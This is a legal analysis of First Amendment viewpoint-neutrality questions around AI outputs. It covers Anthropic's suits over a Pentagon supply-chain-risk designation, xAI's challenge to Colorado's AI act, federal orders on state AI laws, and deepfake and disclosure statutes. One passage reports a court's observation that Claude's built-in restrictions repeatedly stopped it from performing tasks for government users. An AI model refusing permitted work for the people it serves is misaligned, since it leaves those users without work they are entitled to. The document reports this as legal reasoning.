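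In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. Lin found direct evidence of motive in government documents. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

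The government argued that the *Pickering* balance should apply because it had acted as a customer. Lin disagreed, reasoning that the government uses contractual power when it ends a contract or declines to award one, but that it used sovereign power when it permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to boycott it. She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*, because a ban covering agencies with no national security role went far beyond the risk the government claimed to fear. The government's lawyer had declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

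Lin wrote in footnote 10 that she was not deciding whether the government had also discriminated by viewpoint, so her ruling is a precedent on retaliation only. She also wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", which makes the ruling of little use against an agency that simply buys something else. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) reported that she entered final judgment and vacated the designation.

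The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected to it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

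In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit took a view closer to his. It ruled 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. The California statute required a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

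Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. His analysis, reproduced at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for safety rules since its founding, and the department had still hired it. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to the phrases "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" in Hegseth's post, since Hegseth also demanded access for every lawful purpose in that post.

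That chronology is good evidence that the department did not punish Anthropic for its general support of AI regulation. It is weaker evidence against Lin's theory that officials punished the company for taking a contract dispute to the public. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the criticism, so timing alone cannot show which one provoked the response. Lin relied on Michael's complaints about the press to separate them, and required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. The two courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from one department's supply chain, while Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms.

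Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington but did not reach the First Amendment question. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, endorsed her concern that a supplier now becomes a security risk merely by enforcing restrictions the department considers unreasonable. A vendor that publishes honest rules for its model could be in that position.

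Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

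### Three purchasing decisions

An agency might buy a model to draft letters to veterans and tell the vendor that the letters must be warm and brief and must never mention systemic racism. Because the agency signs and sends the letters, they are government speech, and the agency may choose the opinions they express as well as their tone. The vendor can decline the job but has no right to put its own views in the agency's mail. The answer would change if the agency lent the tool to veterans' groups for their own newsletters and kept the same ban, because the groups would then be the speakers and *Rosenberger* would become relevant.

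A second agency finds that a vendor's government model meets every requirement, but rejects the bid because the company's consumer chatbot tells the public that voter identification laws are racist. This looks like an attempt to control speech outside the programme, as in *Alliance for Open Society*. The vendor must still show that the chatbot's answer is the company's own protected speech, which depends on how the chatbot came to give that answer. If the vendor is a new bidder, it faces a further obstacle, because *Umbehr* left open whether new bidders can bring such claims, although Lin included refusals to award contracts among the decisions that courts review under *Pickering*.

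The agency would have a better defence if it had not tested the government version. It could then argue that both products use the same model, so the consumer chatbot's answers are evidence of how the government version will behave. That argument is about quality, and it weakens as the agency learns more about the government version itself. Officials who keep citing the consumer chatbot after their own tests have found no problems are probably objecting to the chatbot's opinions.

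The third agency bars a vendor because the vendor's chief executive published an essay attacking the president's AI policy. Because a person wrote the essay, this case doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech. The essay addresses a matter of public concern, and both courts in the Anthropic litigation treated such advocacy as protected. If the essay is the real reason and the vendor already has a contract, *Umbehr* requires the agency to justify its decision by something other than dislike of the essay's argument. An essay announcing that the company will disable its product in wartime would be different, because it bears on whether the agency can rely on the company to do the work.

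A vendor would struggle to prove that the government excluded it for its criticism. Officials rarely write down that they are punishing criticism, and a company that criticises a policy has often also refused a related contract term. Under Katsas's reasoning, a refusal just before the exclusion could be enough to defeat the claim. Lin would require the government to show that the refusal alone would have led to the same result, which would be harder to believe if the ban covered every agency.

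## How is viewpoint neutrality used for and against state rules on AI outputs?

A state regulating AI products that companies sell to the public cannot rely on the freedom that government has as a customer. Companies have used the First Amendment to challenge state laws on discrimination, sexual images and training data, and in one case they directly accused the state of favoring one viewpoint. Officials also appeal to neutrality, usually to argue that a rival government or a developer has biased the models. xAI makes the companies' argument most fully in its suit against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser.

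### Colorado's algorithmic discrimination act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive state AI statute. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced decisions about a person's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care or similar opportunities. Legislators defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. The word "impact" extended the act to practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm one group, even if no one intended it.

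Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of this discrimination in a system's "intended and contracted uses". They also had to explain publicly how they managed the risks and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Each violation could cost $20,000. The act exempted uses of AI that expand a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

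Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations", partly because it regulated results regardless of intent, and Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025. The legislature responded by delaying it until 30 June 2026.

xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, that the act would force Grok to adopt Colorado's views on fairness and race. It said that any way of complying would require changes to the training data, fine-tuning or model design, which it described as editorial judgments. It cited a published instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well substantiated. It also invoked users' right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, relying on *Lamont*. It called the diversity exemption "textbook viewpoint discrimination" because Colorado penalised only the kinds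 of unequal effect that the state regarded as wrong.

Colorado answers that the act governed consequential decisions, not opinions, so building a chatbot that criticised diversity programmes did not violate it. The exemption also concerned what a business did with a system, such as looking for applicants in new places, which it could do without expressing any view about historical discrimination. By this reasoning, xAI's charge of viewpoint discrimination is weak. Its argument that the act was content-based because it covered hiring but not protein folding is weaker still, since every employment law is limited to employment.

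xAI had a better argument about how far the act reached. A system could count as a substantial factor if it generated "any content" that someone used as a basis for a decision, which could include a written summary or a list of interview questions as well as a score. Because xAI builds its consumer chatbot and its business products on the same model, a change made for employers might also alter what the public reads. The limit to intended and contracted uses would have helped Colorado here, since xAI's consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people. Its business terms do not expressly do so.

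xAI also told the court that the particulars of Grok's design were "irrelevant to this lawsuit". A judge who followed Davila or Conway would probably disagree, because the company's claim to be the speaker depends on which answers its employees actually shaped.

### A biased hire and an opinion on affirmative action

Suppose a Denver warehouse rejects job applicants because a model marked them down for gaps in employment, and many of them are mothers who could do the job. A state that penalises the warehouse is punishing the rejections, and it could impose the same penalty if a recruiter had scored the applicants by hand. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), a case about law schools and military recruiters, the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign but is still a rule about conduct. *Chiles* preserved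 a similar exception for speech bound up with separately unlawful conduct. The state would therefore have a good defence even if the model's score counted as speech.

Now suppose a state requires every chatbot to describe affirmative action as a fair remedy for past discrimination. No one has lost a job, and the state objects to other answers only because readers might believe them. The law discriminates by viewpoint and compels speech, so it would almost certainly fail if the chatbot's answer is protected speech. A law requiring chatbots to call affirmative action unfair would fail for the same reason. So would a law requiring a balanced answer, because *Moody* rejected a state's attempt to impose its own idea of balance on private speech.

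In a harder case between these two, a manager asks a general chatbot whether employers should favour minority applicants, reads its opinion and then rejects someone because of her race. The state can punish the manager for the decision. If it also punishes the developer for the opinion, it moves much closer to regulating what chatbots say about affirmative action. The "any content" language in Colorado's act could have been read to allow that.

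### The federal government joins, and Colorado retreats

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause rather than on free speech. The clause limits when a state may treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The department argued that liability for disparate impact would push developers to discriminate in order to even out results, and that the diversity exemption would permit them to discriminate deliberately (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

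The legal claim was about unequal treatment, but officials complained about viewpoint in public. In the announcement (Justice Department, 2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", and her colleague Brett Shumate objected to laws that "promote ideological bias". A plausible reason for the mismatch is that a federal civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private equal-protection suits of general public importance but does not mention speech claims. Claiming unequal treatment also meant that the department did not have to argue that model outputs are protected speech, a position that a vendor could have quoted against the woke-AI order.

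Colorado replaced the act within three weeks. Legislators introduced a new bill on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no definition of algorithmic discrimination, no duty of reasonable care to prevent it and no diversity exemption. From 1 January 2027, developers of decision-making tools must tell their business customers about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Businesses that use these tools must notify people of that use and, if a decision goes against someone, explain the tool's role. That person can then ask for human review. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies to the decisions, but a developer shares the liability only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended,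 marketed or contracted for.

The new act also excludes general chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, if the developer's usage policy forbids using their content in such decisions. The consumer version of Grok may qualify under xAI's current terms. The business version probably would not unless xAI changed its contracts. Colorado has moved a long way towards regulating decisions such as the warehouse's hiring without regulating what chatbots say.

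No court decided whether the old act violated the First Amendment. Cooper and colleagues reported that, after the federal intervention, xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until Weiser finished writing rules, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against the company until the court had ruled on its injunction request. Repeal would normally make a challenge to the old provisions moot, so xAI may have to amend its complaint to challenge the new ones. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing in October. Weiser had published draft rules in August, and on 26 October business groups asked him to revisit them and allow more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Jena Griswold, who won the November election to succeed him, will take over whatever remains of the dispute.

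### The federal order on state AI laws

President Trump had criticised Colorado's act four months before xAI sued. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on 11 December 2025, he wrote that states were increasingly requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models" and that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order particularly targets laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

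That phrase fits some outputs better than others. If a user asks how many women work as firefighters and a state requires the model to inflate the number, the state has demanded a falsehood. A hiring score is a prediction, and it can accurately match past hiring decisions but fail to identify the best applicant. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned from the company's mostly male applicants to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Correcting that tool would not have made it less truthful. But a lender whose scores predict repayment equally well for every group may have to give up some accuracy to equalise approval rates, and the administration's objection is stronger in that case.

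Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome ones by 11 March 2026. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

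The results have been modest. The Justice Department set up its task force in January and joined the Colorado suit in April, although its announcement did not mention the task force. Cooper and colleagues report that Commerce had still not released its list on 29 April. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration issued a proposal in July against state AI laws it considers ideological, and that the proposal named Colorado's act even though the state had already repealed it. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling, a statute or an agency acting under authority from Congress.

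Critics see an inconsistency between this campaign and the woke-AI order. In a March 2026 legislative framework, which xAI quoted in its complaint, the White House said that government must not use AI to "dictate right and wrong-think". Yet the same administration tells companies seeking federal contracts which ideas about race and sex their models must not favour.

The administration can reply that Colorado was regulating private products, while federal agencies are choosing their own tools. Order 14365 is consistent with that distinction, since Trump said that his proposed federal legislation should not override state rules on a state's own AI purchases. Colorado could still refuse to buy a model it considered unfair to minority applicants. The reply is a good legal defence of the purchasing policy, subject to the limits that apply when a condition extends to a vendor's other products,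 but it does not show that the administration is neutral about the ideas.

The reply would also fail if the Federal Trade Commission went beyond challenging state laws and used the deception theory against developers. A company might choose for its own reasons to have its image generator show doctors of varied races. If the commission treated that choice as deceptive without evidence that the company had misled customers about it, the federal government would be regulating private outputs because it disagreed with the judgment behind them.

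### Deepfakes, sexual images and training data

Other state laws target outputs more directly, and courts have tested them differently. California's AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive AI-made or altered material around an election. It required parodies to carry a label at least as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He said the label would have filled his screen.

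Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It covered fake depictions of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, so it was more likely to cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe than one of her rescuing a child. California had a serious interest in fair elections, but it could answer deceptive videos with its own speech and rely on narrower laws such as defamation. Mendez also blocked a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, but under the federal statute that protects websites from liability for users' posts. Neither ruling depended on whether a model can speak, because Kohls had written and published the video himself.

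Minnesota's HF 1606 is harder to describe as viewpoint discrimination because it applies equally whether the user wants to mock the person depicted or flatter her. It bans "nudification" technology, which generates a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image, and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law is content-based and overbroad, meaning it prohibits a substantial amount of protected expression along with images the state may ban. If a court accepts that the images are speech and that the law regulates them based on their content, Minnesota would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny even without any viewpoint discrimination. The state's interest in protecting people from sexual humiliation is much stronger than an interest in correcting people's politics, so the argument would mostly be about how narrowly legislators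 wrote the ban. Masnick, who mocked xAI's timing in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), also thinks the law is not narrowly tailored.

The trial judge has not decided that question. He refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks these suits.

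Disclosure laws require the company to speak but do not regulate its model's outputs. The more lenient test for these laws comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

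In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Justice Thomas, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to disclose only a fact about themselves, that they were unlicensed, but the Court found that rule too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

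California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, looks closer to the disclosure rule upheld in *Zauderer*. The summary describes the company's own product, and a developer can list its sources without endorsing a view about them. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's challenge proceeds, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

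Colorado's original disclosure rules were more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than their replacement, because developers had to explain how they managed "algorithmic discrimination" as the state defined it. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought those reports would require companies to take positions on contested subjects. Colorado's replacement act mostly requires developers to disclose training-data categories, intended uses and known limitations, which they can describe without accepting the state's view of fairness.

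### Missouri's letters about presidential rankings

Officials can also pressure developers without passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had reportedly ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records on how the companies design and train their chatbots. He also suggested that the companies might be violating the state's consumer protection law and could lose their federal immunity for users' posts.

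Missouri may investigate consumer fraud, and Bailey would have a factual claim to test if a company advertised its chatbot as politically impartial while secretly instructing it to rank one president last. But he relied mainly on chatbot rankings of presidents from "best to worst" on antisemitism, which are judgments that no record can prove true or false. Bailey presented his inquiry as a defence of unbiased information, much as Texas had presented its platform law, but he objected to a specific answer about one politician.

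*Vullo* bars officials from using the threat of legal punishment to suppress speech, and an investigation can be enough of a threat. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for the media watchdog's records, because he had probably made it in retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company would find a retaliation claim harder to prove. Media Matters' employees wrote its articles, but the company would first have to show that the ranking was its own speech, or rely on its users' right to read it. It would also have to be willing to sue, which would cost more than changing the answer.
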